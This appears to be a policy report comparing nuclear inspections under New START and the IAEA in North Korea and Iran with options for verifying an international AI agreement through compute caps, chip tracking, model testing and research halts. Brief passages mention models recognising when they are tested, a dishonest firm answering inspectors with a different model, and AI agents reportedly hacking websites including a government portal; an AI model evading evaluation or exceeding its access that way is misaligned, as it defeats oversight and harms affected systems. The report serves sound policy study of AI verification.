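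Satellite monitoring would spare the United States and Russia from having foreign officers on their bases, but it still requires cooperation, and the two governments now cooperate even less than such monitoring normally assumes. Their promise not to interfere with each other's satellites expired with New START. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that if an early-warning satellite now goes blind, analysts could suspect that an attack has begun. The two countries still notify each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

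### North Korea puts the inspectors out

The IAEA's experience in North Korea shows how fast an international inspectorate can lose access. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment in breach of the 1994 freeze, and the fuel oil deliveries stopped. In December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals at Yongbyon, disabled its cameras and ordered its inspectors to leave, and the last were gone by the end of the month.

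On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea had given notice once before, in 1993, and halted the withdrawal a day before it took effect. It now claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The IAEA's Board reported the matter to the Security Council in February. The Council discussed it in April but took no action.

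The inspectors left good records of the fuel they had monitored, about 8,000 used rods holding some 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, or at least three significant quantities. When North Korea said it had reprocessed the rods, other governments therefore knew roughly how much material it had. That knowledge did not slow the programme, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

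Inspectors returned to North Korea in July 2007, after talks among six countries, including the United States and China, produced a new deal in which North Korea would shut down its Yongbyon plants in exchange for fuel and political concessions. This time IAEA inspectors checked that the plants were closed while American specialists supervised work to disable them. In April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea ordered both groups out in response, within days of each other. It tested a second nuclear device in May.

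Both forms of inspection faced the same crisis at the same site and failed at the same time. The IAEA's independence did not help, because a Security Council statement prompted the break. In November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. It had apparently equipped the hall after the inspectors left.

The IAEA still reports on North Korea every year, using satellite images and other open information. It can describe a reactor's cooling water or a new roof at Yongbyon, but it cannot measure any plutonium or uranium. In effect, it is now limited to the kind of remote monitoring that states do with their own technical means, and it has less equipment than the great powers.

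### Iran from the 2015 deal to the strikes

Iran's case is harder to judge because Iran never left the NPT. In July 2015 it agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The IAEA monitored the work continuously, and Iran also applied the Additional Protocol. The seven governments and the European Union made the rules and discussed disputes, while the IAEA collected the evidence.

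Inspections under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal worked. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, objecting among other things that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in 2022 it removed the cameras the IAEA had installed under the deal. Inspectors still visited declared plants, but they lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

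On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. The amount of uranium-235 in it follows directly:

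440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

This is why people often say that Iran had enough for ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Reaching 60 per cent takes about 97 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, so little enrichment remains.

The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of Iran's enriched uranium survive at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That alone would be nearly five significant quantities. The fate of the rest is unclear, and it would be easy to hide. Stored as uranium hexafluoride, the form centrifuge plants use, all 440.9 kilograms would fill only about 130 litres, less than a bathtub, though Iran would have to divide it among many small containers for safety. The whole load would fit in a van, so satellites that can count missile silos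 would be little help in finding it.

The IAEA aims to check material of this kind about once a month, but by November 2026 it had not seen the stockpile for 17 months. Inspectors had lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera records that shows where material has been. Another visit to the site would not be enough to restore it. They would have to find and measure everything again, and work out whether any shortfall had burned, leaked or gone elsewhere.

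### The memorandum and the referral

Two attempts to restore access failed. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. Later that month, Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 deal, using a procedure designed to prevent a veto by any permanent member. Iran formally dropped the Cairo arrangement in November, after the Board passed another resolution demanding information.

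The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear facilities again. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. It allowed 60 days to negotiate a final deal, eased sanctions on Iranian oil and provided for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA was to supervise the nuclear work. Johnson reports in *US-Iran deal* that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, welcomed the recognition of its "indispensable role" and offered to work out the practical steps with both sides.

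Within a week, the United States and Iran were arguing over what the memorandum meant. Grossi said that supervising nuclear work obviously required inspections and that the only question was when. Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, answered that any such issue would be decided only in a final agreement, after the other side had acted to end all sanctions. Yamaguchi and Gambrell (2026), in *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating*, describe similar contradictions over frozen funds and the fighting in Lebanon. The memorandum named the inspector but did not settle when inspectors could enter, so Iran could leave access until the end of the negotiations.

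No final deal followed. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The IAEA's Statute requires this step, but the Board had put it off three times since its finding in June 2025, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Western governments had evidently been holding back the referral as a bargaining tool.

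Iran had threatened to retaliate, but it admitted inspectors to the undamaged Bushehr power station, and nowhere else, from 12 to 15 September, days after the vote. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the IAEA has never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed shortly before the 2025 strikes. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. On 13 November it told its members that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material.

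### Iran's reasons and the replies

Iranian officials have given several reasons for keeping inspectors away from the bombed sites, the most practical of which is safety. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said that American and Israeli strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". Mohammad Eslami, who heads the country's atomic energy organisation, wants an agreed protocol for inspecting sites damaged in war, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet.

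The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that Grossi had repeatedly found no technical obstacle and that his inspectors were ready to go. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they accused Iran of "stonewalling". The IAEA was milder in its November report, where it accepted that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and suggested "incremental steps" towards normal inspection, according to the Hürriyet Daily News. Iran's safety argument would be stronger if it had taken up that offer, or at least reported on the material in writing, which does not require anyone to enter a damaged tunnel.

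Iran also argues that what inspectors learn could help its enemies choose targets, and has accused Grossi of passing information to the United States and Israel. Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* summarises these complaints. The Jewish Press' editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) answers that openness is the best protection against attack. But openness did not protect the plants bombed in June 2025, which were under IAEA inspection at the time.

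The danger to Iran is greater now than it was then. Foreign governments had known for years where the main enrichment plants were, but now they most want to know where the surviving uranium is, and the IAEA cannot account for that uranium without learning its location. This is a severe case of the transparency-security trade-off. The inspectors work for neither enemy, but the United States sits on the Board that receives their reports.

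Another Iranian condition is that the IAEA first condemn the strikes. Eslami repeated it on 29 November, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi has said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but that statement does not condemn the two governments by name. Iran's critics point out that nothing in the NPT suspends inspections until the agency makes a political statement. That is a strong legal answer, but many governments will see some justice in Iran's complaint that its attackers are among those demanding access.

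Gharibabadi made the complaint most sharply in September, in a post quoted in Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance*. He wrote that the attackers had disrupted verification and then used "that very disruption as a pretext" for a resolution. He was right about the lost access, but it wasn't the whole case, since the Board's finding came a day before the first bombs fell and concerned older questions.

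Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian told an American broadcaster in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider settlement. Wells Griffith, the US ambassador to the IAEA, said that safeguards obligations "are not optional". Iran treats inspection as a concession to trade, much as it was under New START, while the Western governments treat it as a standing duty that Iran accepted when it joined the NPT.

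### What an international body keeps

The IAEA still has, first, Iran's duty under its safeguards agreement, which remains in force as long as Iran stays in the NPT. New START's obligations, by contrast, ended on a fixed date. A state can also leave the NPT, as North Korea did, which makes the difference smaller. But Iran would lose some diplomatic support by leaving, and so far it has preferred to argue about how the agreement applies.

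Any member can also cite the IAEA's records. Everyone in the dispute, including American officials, starts from its estimate of 440.9 kilograms. After 2023 no neutral body could offer an equivalent figure for Russian warheads, so other states had to rely on American assessments or independent researchers. The IAEA's estimate becomes less useful over time, though, because it describes the stockpile before two rounds of bombing.

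The IAEA Board lets governments vote on whether a state has complied, but the effect of its votes depends on what the Security Council does next. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and then imposed sanctions in stages. When the Board reported Iran again, Russia and China joined Iran in a 2026 statement that the referral had no legal basis, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely. The same division on the Council has already damaged the UN's work on North Korea, where a Russian veto in March 2024 ended the expert panel that monitored sanctions.

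There is little sign that any of this has by itself changed a determined government's behaviour. Iran went on enriching uranium through the sanctions resolutions of 2006 to 2010, and the restored sanctions of 2025 did not reopen the bombed plants to inspectors. Sanctions may have helped bring Iran to the 2015 deal, but American and European measures against its oil and banks probably mattered more than the Security Council's. In both countries, inspectors regained substantial access only when governments reached a political agreement that included the United States.

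Once governments reached an agreement, however, the IAEA could act quickly. Its inspectors were back at Yongbyon five months after the 2007 agreement. In 2026, two governments that had just been at war named it as the supervisor, at a time when Iran was very unlikely to admit American officers. The United States and Russia have no such body to turn to. Elliott says the chain through which experienced American inspectors and negotiators taught the next generation "has been broken now", although he thinks it can be rebuilt.

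The limits lasted better under New START. After inspections stopped, Russia stayed at or very near 1,550 warheads for at least two years, while North Korea built bombs. But Russia had little to gain by cheating, because it already had a full arsenal, had planned its new missiles around the treaty's numbers, and could expect the United States to match any large increase. American satellites would also probably have detected a large breach. North Korea stood to gain its first nuclear weapon, and no other government could see inside the plant where it separated plutonium.

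## What an AI agreement would have to verify, and who could be allowed to look

After American inspectors stopped visiting Russia, satellites could still count its missile silos. Satellites can also find the large data centres that house artificial intelligence (AI) chips, but they cannot show what the chips are computing. An AI agreement would need evidence of that, and private companies own most of these data centres.

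An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called its weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means having thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both take computing power, or compute, usually measured in operations such as single additions or multiplications.

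Governments already treat compute as a rough sign of how capable a model is. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

Inspectors would need different evidence for each kind of rule, such as a cap on training compute, a duty to test models before release, or a halt to certain research.

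### A cap on training compute

A cap would forbid any training run above a set number of operations. To exceed it, a developer needs enough chips for long enough:

chips = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

The H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and that researchers often use as a unit, does about 10^15 operations per second. Suppose a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice and trains for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. A run of 10^27 operations then takes

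10^27 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 320,000 chips

Nvidia's later B200 does about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, so the same run takes two-fifths as many. Newer chips are faster still.

| Size of run | H100s for 90 days | Power for the H100s | B200s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 320,000 | 320 megawatts | 130,000 |
| 10^26 operations | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | 13,000 |
| 10^25 operations | 3,200 | 3.2 megawatts | 1,300 |

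The power figures assume 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, an estimate from Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). They find that satellites can reliably spot a 10-megawatt data centre by its cooling equipment, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. This finding comes from a single test on public satellite images, in which a program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. One of the four drew 3.2 megawatts, the same amount the 10^25 run needs. Intelligence agencies may do better.

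A site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years for a run of 10^27 operations but a month for one of 10^25. Outside monitoring could therefore handle much of the verification for a cap at 10^27, while a cap at 10^25 would require accounting for nearly every large batch of chips. Even the higher cap might be evaded, because 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^27 run in under ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide that many chips but cannot rule it out. Four treaty proposals they compare set strict caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

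A developer might also divide one training run among several smaller sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained modest models across continents over ordinary internet connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret buildings.

Chips already sold are harder to track than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has identified which companies own 15.7 million of the about 20.2 million sold. They expect further work to leave roughly a million with no known owner. If one government held that million, it could do three 10^27 training runs at once.

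Inspectors must also find out what the declared chips are doing. One method, compute accounting, resembles the IAEA's accounting for plutonium. The operator lists every job, and inspectors check that the jobs add up to the time the chips were running. As with plutonium, large sites are the hardest to check. A site with 320,000 H100s takes about 90 days to complete a run of 10^27 operations, so an unexplained 1 per cent of its work over that period would be enough for a run of 10^25.

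Inspectors could check the declared jobs with power meters, which would show whether the chips worked harder than those jobs required, and with network devices that sample the data passing between chips. They could also repeat part of a training run. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so an inspector can pick two consecutive copies at random, redo the training between them with the declared code and data, and see whether the result roughly matches the later copy. A dishonest operator might fabricate a record that passes, and researchers are still developing tests to catch that.

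Scher and Thiergart suggest a check that does not require reading anyone's code. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while sending text answers to users requires very little. Inspectors could confirm that an operator had divided its chips into groups of, say, 128, with only slow connections between groups. The chips could then serve customers but would be very inefficient at large-scale training. This would need only existing networking equipment, visits and cameras. However, the slow connections would hamper legitimate work with images and video, and the check becomes less reliable as developers learn to train with less communication.

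### Safety tests before release

Suppose an agreement lets a company release a powerful model only after testing it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Inspectors would have to establish that the company ran the tests, reported the results truthfully and released the same model it had tested.

A cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights, could help with the last of these. The string reveals nothing about the weights but changes if anyone alters them, so matching strings show that the tested and released models are identical. This only works if inspectors trust the equipment that produces the strings. Companies also keep adjusting models after release, so the agreement would have to state which changes require new tests.

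Inspectors could also gather evidence by interviewing members of the testing team separately about what they had found. Trying out the company's public products would reveal much less. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a dishonest company might recognise the inspectors' questions and answer them with a different model. Such checks would also miss models that a company or government uses privately. To find those, inspectors would need the same chip records they would use to verify a compute cap.

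Even a perfectly verified test may not show that a model is safe. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing models as still at an early stage. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to interpret. An inspectorate could therefore prove that a company had followed the rule even though its model was still dangerous.

### A halt to certain research

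Better training methods let developers build a more capable model with the same compute, so capping compute would not by itself stop progress. Some proposals would therefore also halt research into these methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures for checking compliance with a halt, including code reviews, auditors inside laboratories, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers.

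Chip records are much weaker evidence here. About half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations in total. At the speed assumed above, eight H100s would finish that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

Inspectors would have to rely mainly on people. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the most capable systems. There are precedents for watching and rewarding such experts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

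Researchers working in secret would eventually want a big data centre to test their ideas, because many that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. Inspectors there could review the training code for unfamiliar methods.

This evidence will weaken if AI systems take over the research, because fewer people will know about a secret project and AI systems won't report one unless someone builds them to. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Scher, who also helped write a draft treaty that includes such a halt, warns that governments could use some of these measures for political repression.

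### Combining the methods

Whatever the rule, Baker and colleagues divide the job into four tasks:

1. confirm that the declared work took place as described;
2. confirm that it obeyed the rule;
3. confirm that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
4. confirm that there are no undeclared data centres.

Verifiers test correctness by checking the declared work, and completeness by looking for undeclared work or sites. Completeness is the harder of the two to verify, as it is in nuclear safeguards.

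They then propose six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four tasks:

- security features built into the chips, which would sign a record of what the chips ran;
- devices that sample the data passing between chips;
- power meters and other sensors, combined with repeating declared work on trusted chips;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

If three layers of verification worked independently and each caught half of all violations, together they would catch seven out of eight (1 − 0.5^3). But a state that wants to cheat will choose the kind of violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If they catch nine in ten false declarations but only one in five hidden data centres, the state will build a hidden data centre.

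The layers are also not fully independent, because interviews, whistleblowers and some intelligence work could all fail if a government involves only a few loyal people. Such secrecy is difficult now because developing a leading model takes a large staff. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce these numbers, although people would probably still build the data centres and run the organisations.

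### What is ready

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after that effort.

Scher and Thiergart also think that most of the methods need years of development, but that inspectors with physical access could make up for some of the missing technology. Ansari rated 20 hardware measures and found that the ones an international treaty would most need, such as tamper-resistant meters inside chips, are the least developed. The measures that are ready include cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring and site visits.

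One of the more advanced methods checks where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a question and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light,

maximum distance = 300,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres from it. Several servers together could show roughly where the chip is, but not which building it is in.

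Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think the United States could start using this method within about a year to enforce its chip export limits. Scher and Thiergart allowed two to four years. The estimates differ partly because the assumed opponents differ. An exporting country worries mostly about smugglers, while treaty verification must withstand a government that owns the chip and can spend billions on defeating its security.

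| Method | Estimated time until usable | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Now | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Register of chips and owners | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) | Misses chips nobody declares |
| Visits to count chips | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) | The host must admit inspectors |
| Location checks by reply time | One year (Avellar and Grunewald) to four (Scher and Thiergart) | Someone could copy the chip's secret key |
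| Monitoring devices beside the chips | Several months (Harack and colleagues) to about three years (Scher and Thiergart) | Interpreting the data; both sides must trust the devices |
| Meters inside the chips | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more to spread (Ansari) | Operators must replace existing chips |

The shortest time estimate for monitoring devices looks optimistic. Baker and colleagues note that precise measurements might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices, and that nobody has fully solved how to tell from outside what a chip is doing. They want governments to run pilot projects and pay experts to attack the systems.

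Simple methods such as site visits can also fail. Avellar and Grunewald rate these visits as highly effective, but in 2026 US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of staging an inspection with dummy machines. Inspectors need to test the equipment as well as count it. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that the inspectorate ask the owner at short notice to send back particular chips, which requires no visit.

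### What a foreign inspector could learn

A model's weights are a file, so a spy who copies them can run the model without paying for its training, whereas an inspector who sees a warhead does not obtain one. Algorithms are even easier to take, since a valuable training method may be a small idea that an expert can remember.

Other secrets belong to people outside the company. Customers put business plans, medical questions and private messages into AI systems, and a foreign government would learn a great deal from reading them. If armed forces or intelligence agencies use the same data centre, records of the work done there could reveal their plans.

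Even a list of data centres is sensitive, because a rival could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But Iran's enemies bombed plants that the IAEA was inspecting. Harack and colleagues suggest that armed forces could put their chips in movable containers, with monitoring equipment that reports how the chips are used but not exactly where they are. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing it.

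The transparency-security trade-off therefore depends on the rule being verified. Counting chips to verify a compute cap reveals the least. Testing a model exposes its weights unless the test hides them. Verifying a research halt could be the riskiest, because inspectors must understand the newest methods to recognise a banned one. They might then spread the knowledge the halt was meant to contain, just as IAEA inspectors could have spread knowledge of warhead design by inspecting the weapons.

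These differences suggest different inspectors for different evidence.

| Evidence | What an outsider might learn | Who could plausibly collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Location and size of data centres | Rival or international inspectors, under managed access |
| Power and network data | How busy a site is and what kind of work it does | Devices that both sides have examined |
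| Repeated work and model tests | Weights, algorithms, customer data | A jointly secured computer that reports only the result |
| Interviews | Research plans and the names of key staff | Foreign or international inspectors, with a host official present |
| Research code | The newest methods | The host's own staff, or software that both sides trust |

A host official who sat in on interviews might protect secrets, but would also discourage witnesses from admitting violations. Baker and colleagues would therefore give employees regular contact with inspectors and ways to report anonymously.

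### Checks that hide the data

Researchers want to give AI inspectors something like the Trilateral Initiative's information barrier, which would show them a result but not the data behind it. One approach uses confidential computing, which some AI chips already support. The developer encrypts its model, and the inspectorate encrypts its test questions. Both read and approve a program in advance, and only that program, running on a particular chip, can decrypt the model and the questions. The chip then signs the result to show which program produced it.

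Harack and colleagues would add a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. While a company trains or runs a model, equipment at its own site produces commitments to the code and data. Later the company sends the encrypted code and data to the neutral centre. Computers there confirm that the code and data match the commitments, run the checks and report only the outcome.

The inspectorate needs to keep some questions secret, because a developer who knew them could prepare the model to pass. Limiting the output still protects the developer. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 1,000 bits of information, while a leading model's weights run to trillions of bits.

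Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing in a pilot project with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools. Those conditions are very different from a treaty between rivals. According to Ansari, confidential computing on AI chips could not yet cover work spread across several chips, whereas a large training run uses thousands. Confidential computing also has a mixed security record. By Intel's count, researchers and the manufacturers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024 alone.

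The harder problem is trusting the hardware, as it was with the machine that Russia demonstrated at Sarov. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Washington would therefore have to trust chips from China's Huawei, and Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's. Replacing them would be very expensive, since Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

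Separate monitoring devices avoid some of this difficulty because they can use older, simpler chips that both sides make together or inspect. Guards from both sides can also control what enters and leaves a neutral data centre. Neither solution has to be perfect, and Ansari argues that equipment should meet the same standard as an IAEA seal, which a determined state cannot break without leaving evidence.

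### How AI differs from nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have always dealt with some private firms, but private companies build the most advanced AI systems and own most of the chips. A government that signs an agreement must therefore be able to make its companies open their data centres to inspectors. If an inspectorate finds a violation, it must work out whether the company acted alone. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations, so that a failure to report would be evidence of involvement.

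Inspectors cannot account for software the way they account for nuclear material, because a company can copy a model without reducing its own stock. They can count chips, but a count doesn't reveal what the chips were used for. A centrifuge that has made highly enriched uranium leaves particles behind, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model keeps no trace of it. Inspectors would therefore need a continuous record of how chips are used instead of an annual count.

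A company can also rent computing power from a cloud provider in another country. Inspecting all the data centres in one state would then show only part of what its companies were doing. Cloud providers' billing records already include which chips a customer used and for how long, and Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors check these records. However, a customer could divide its work among several providers, and the providers would notice only if they shared information. An agreement would need the cooperation of every country with large data centres, including some that develop no advanced AI.

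AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. The IAEA can use 8 kilograms of plutonium as its standard for decades because physics does not change. Ansari reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, while better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. If that amount halved every year, an ability that took 10^27 operations would take 10^25 in less than seven years, and the data centre needed would shrink from one that satellites can easily detect to one they would probably miss. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training that typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute.

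Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could permanently stop a given ability from spreading. They think it could be used to monitor the newest models and give governments time to prepare defences. Koopmanschap and Barten reach the compatible conclusion that finding hidden chips will become impractical before tracking new chips or monitoring known ones does.

In one respect, AI is easier to control than nuclear material. Many countries mine uranium, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of these chips, three firms supply the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors at these sites could count nearly every new advanced chip.

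That concentration also gives a few governments much power over the rest. Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence, which would enforce a rule as well as verify it. Countries that buy their chips abroad would have good reason to refuse if the United States alone controlled the licences. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown might reassure them, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such a system in detail.

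The advantage may not last either, since China is spending heavily to make advanced chips without foreign help. By Ansari's figures, developing meters inside chips and spreading them widely enough to matter would take five and a half to eight years. If Chinese factories caught up before then, an agreement could no longer rely on a few suppliers to install the meters and would depend on China choosing to build them into its own chips.

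## Bilateral, international and combined proposals for AI

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and began a new dialogue in 2026, but by early December 2026 neither had publicly offered to let the other inspect anything. Companies in these two countries train most of the leading models, so if either government refused to admit inspectors, they would miss much of what an AI agreement is meant to control.

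### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from nonstate actors, according to CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit*, but neither government announced a formal pact. The American list of results, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not include AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that on 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI.

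The first round of the new dialogue took place in September, during trade negotiations led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington later that month, and this time the two governments' accounts matched. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists the same two items but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

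An incident channel between the United States and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the American company OpenAI admitted its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would want to assure Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in the article, asks what counts as an incident and who would answer at each end. Beijing would also have to trust the American explanation, because a message channel gives neither side access to the evidence.

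On 10 November Bessent outlined plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for preserving human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day Trump told reporters the two leaders would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details.

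Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. A foreign inspector could hardly check whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or just approved it, so the promise depends almost entirely on good faith.

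The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from UDN. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The talks are also vulnerable to the trade dispute. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and a trade truce expires in January, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. Holding the AI dialogue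 within the trade talks gives it senior officials and regular meetings, but a failed tariff deal could end the dialogue. Russia and the United States lost their missile inspections in a similar way, because of a war unrelated to warhead counts.

### Inspection by the two powers

A bilateral agreement could begin sooner than any other kind because only two governments would have to sign it. It is also the only form Trump has spoken of favourably. Each side would send its own specialists, trust their reports and compare them with its own intelligence.

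The New START method would suit a cap on training compute fairly well. Each government would list its large data centres and the chips in them, mark the servers with identifiers, and let the other side choose a few sites to visit at short notice. Inspectors would also need power or network records to learn whether the chips were used together for one large training run.

The main objection is that a rival's inspector could steal a model by copying its weights. Both sides would want to keep inspectors away from code and weights, so this design only suits rules that inspectors can check from outside the computers. A duty to test models or a halt to research would be much harder to verify this way.

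Even a list of chips could cause problems. The United States restricts the sale of its best chips to China, and American officials suspect that smugglers evade the rules. An honest Chinese declaration would show the United States which banned chips had arrived and roughly how many. China would therefore have a reason to leave those chips off the list, and if American inspectors found them, they would report a breach of the agreement. The two governments could avoid this by promising not to use declarations to enforce export controls. That would be a large concession for the United States, which tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

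The two sides are also unequal. Chan thinks Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident that the United States is ahead. But the country that is ahead has more to lose from revealing its methods, and the country that is behind has less reason to accept a cap that would freeze the gap. The INF Treaty worked between unequal forces because it left each side's main arsenal alone, but a cap on AI training would apply to each side's most valuable systems.

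### An international AI agency

An international agency would apply the same rule to every country with large data centres. There are several proposals for such an agency, including Mark Robinson's 2025 plan in *International Affairs*. Following the IAEA's model, members would declare their chips and largest training runs, the agency's staff would check the declarations, and a board of governments would judge them.

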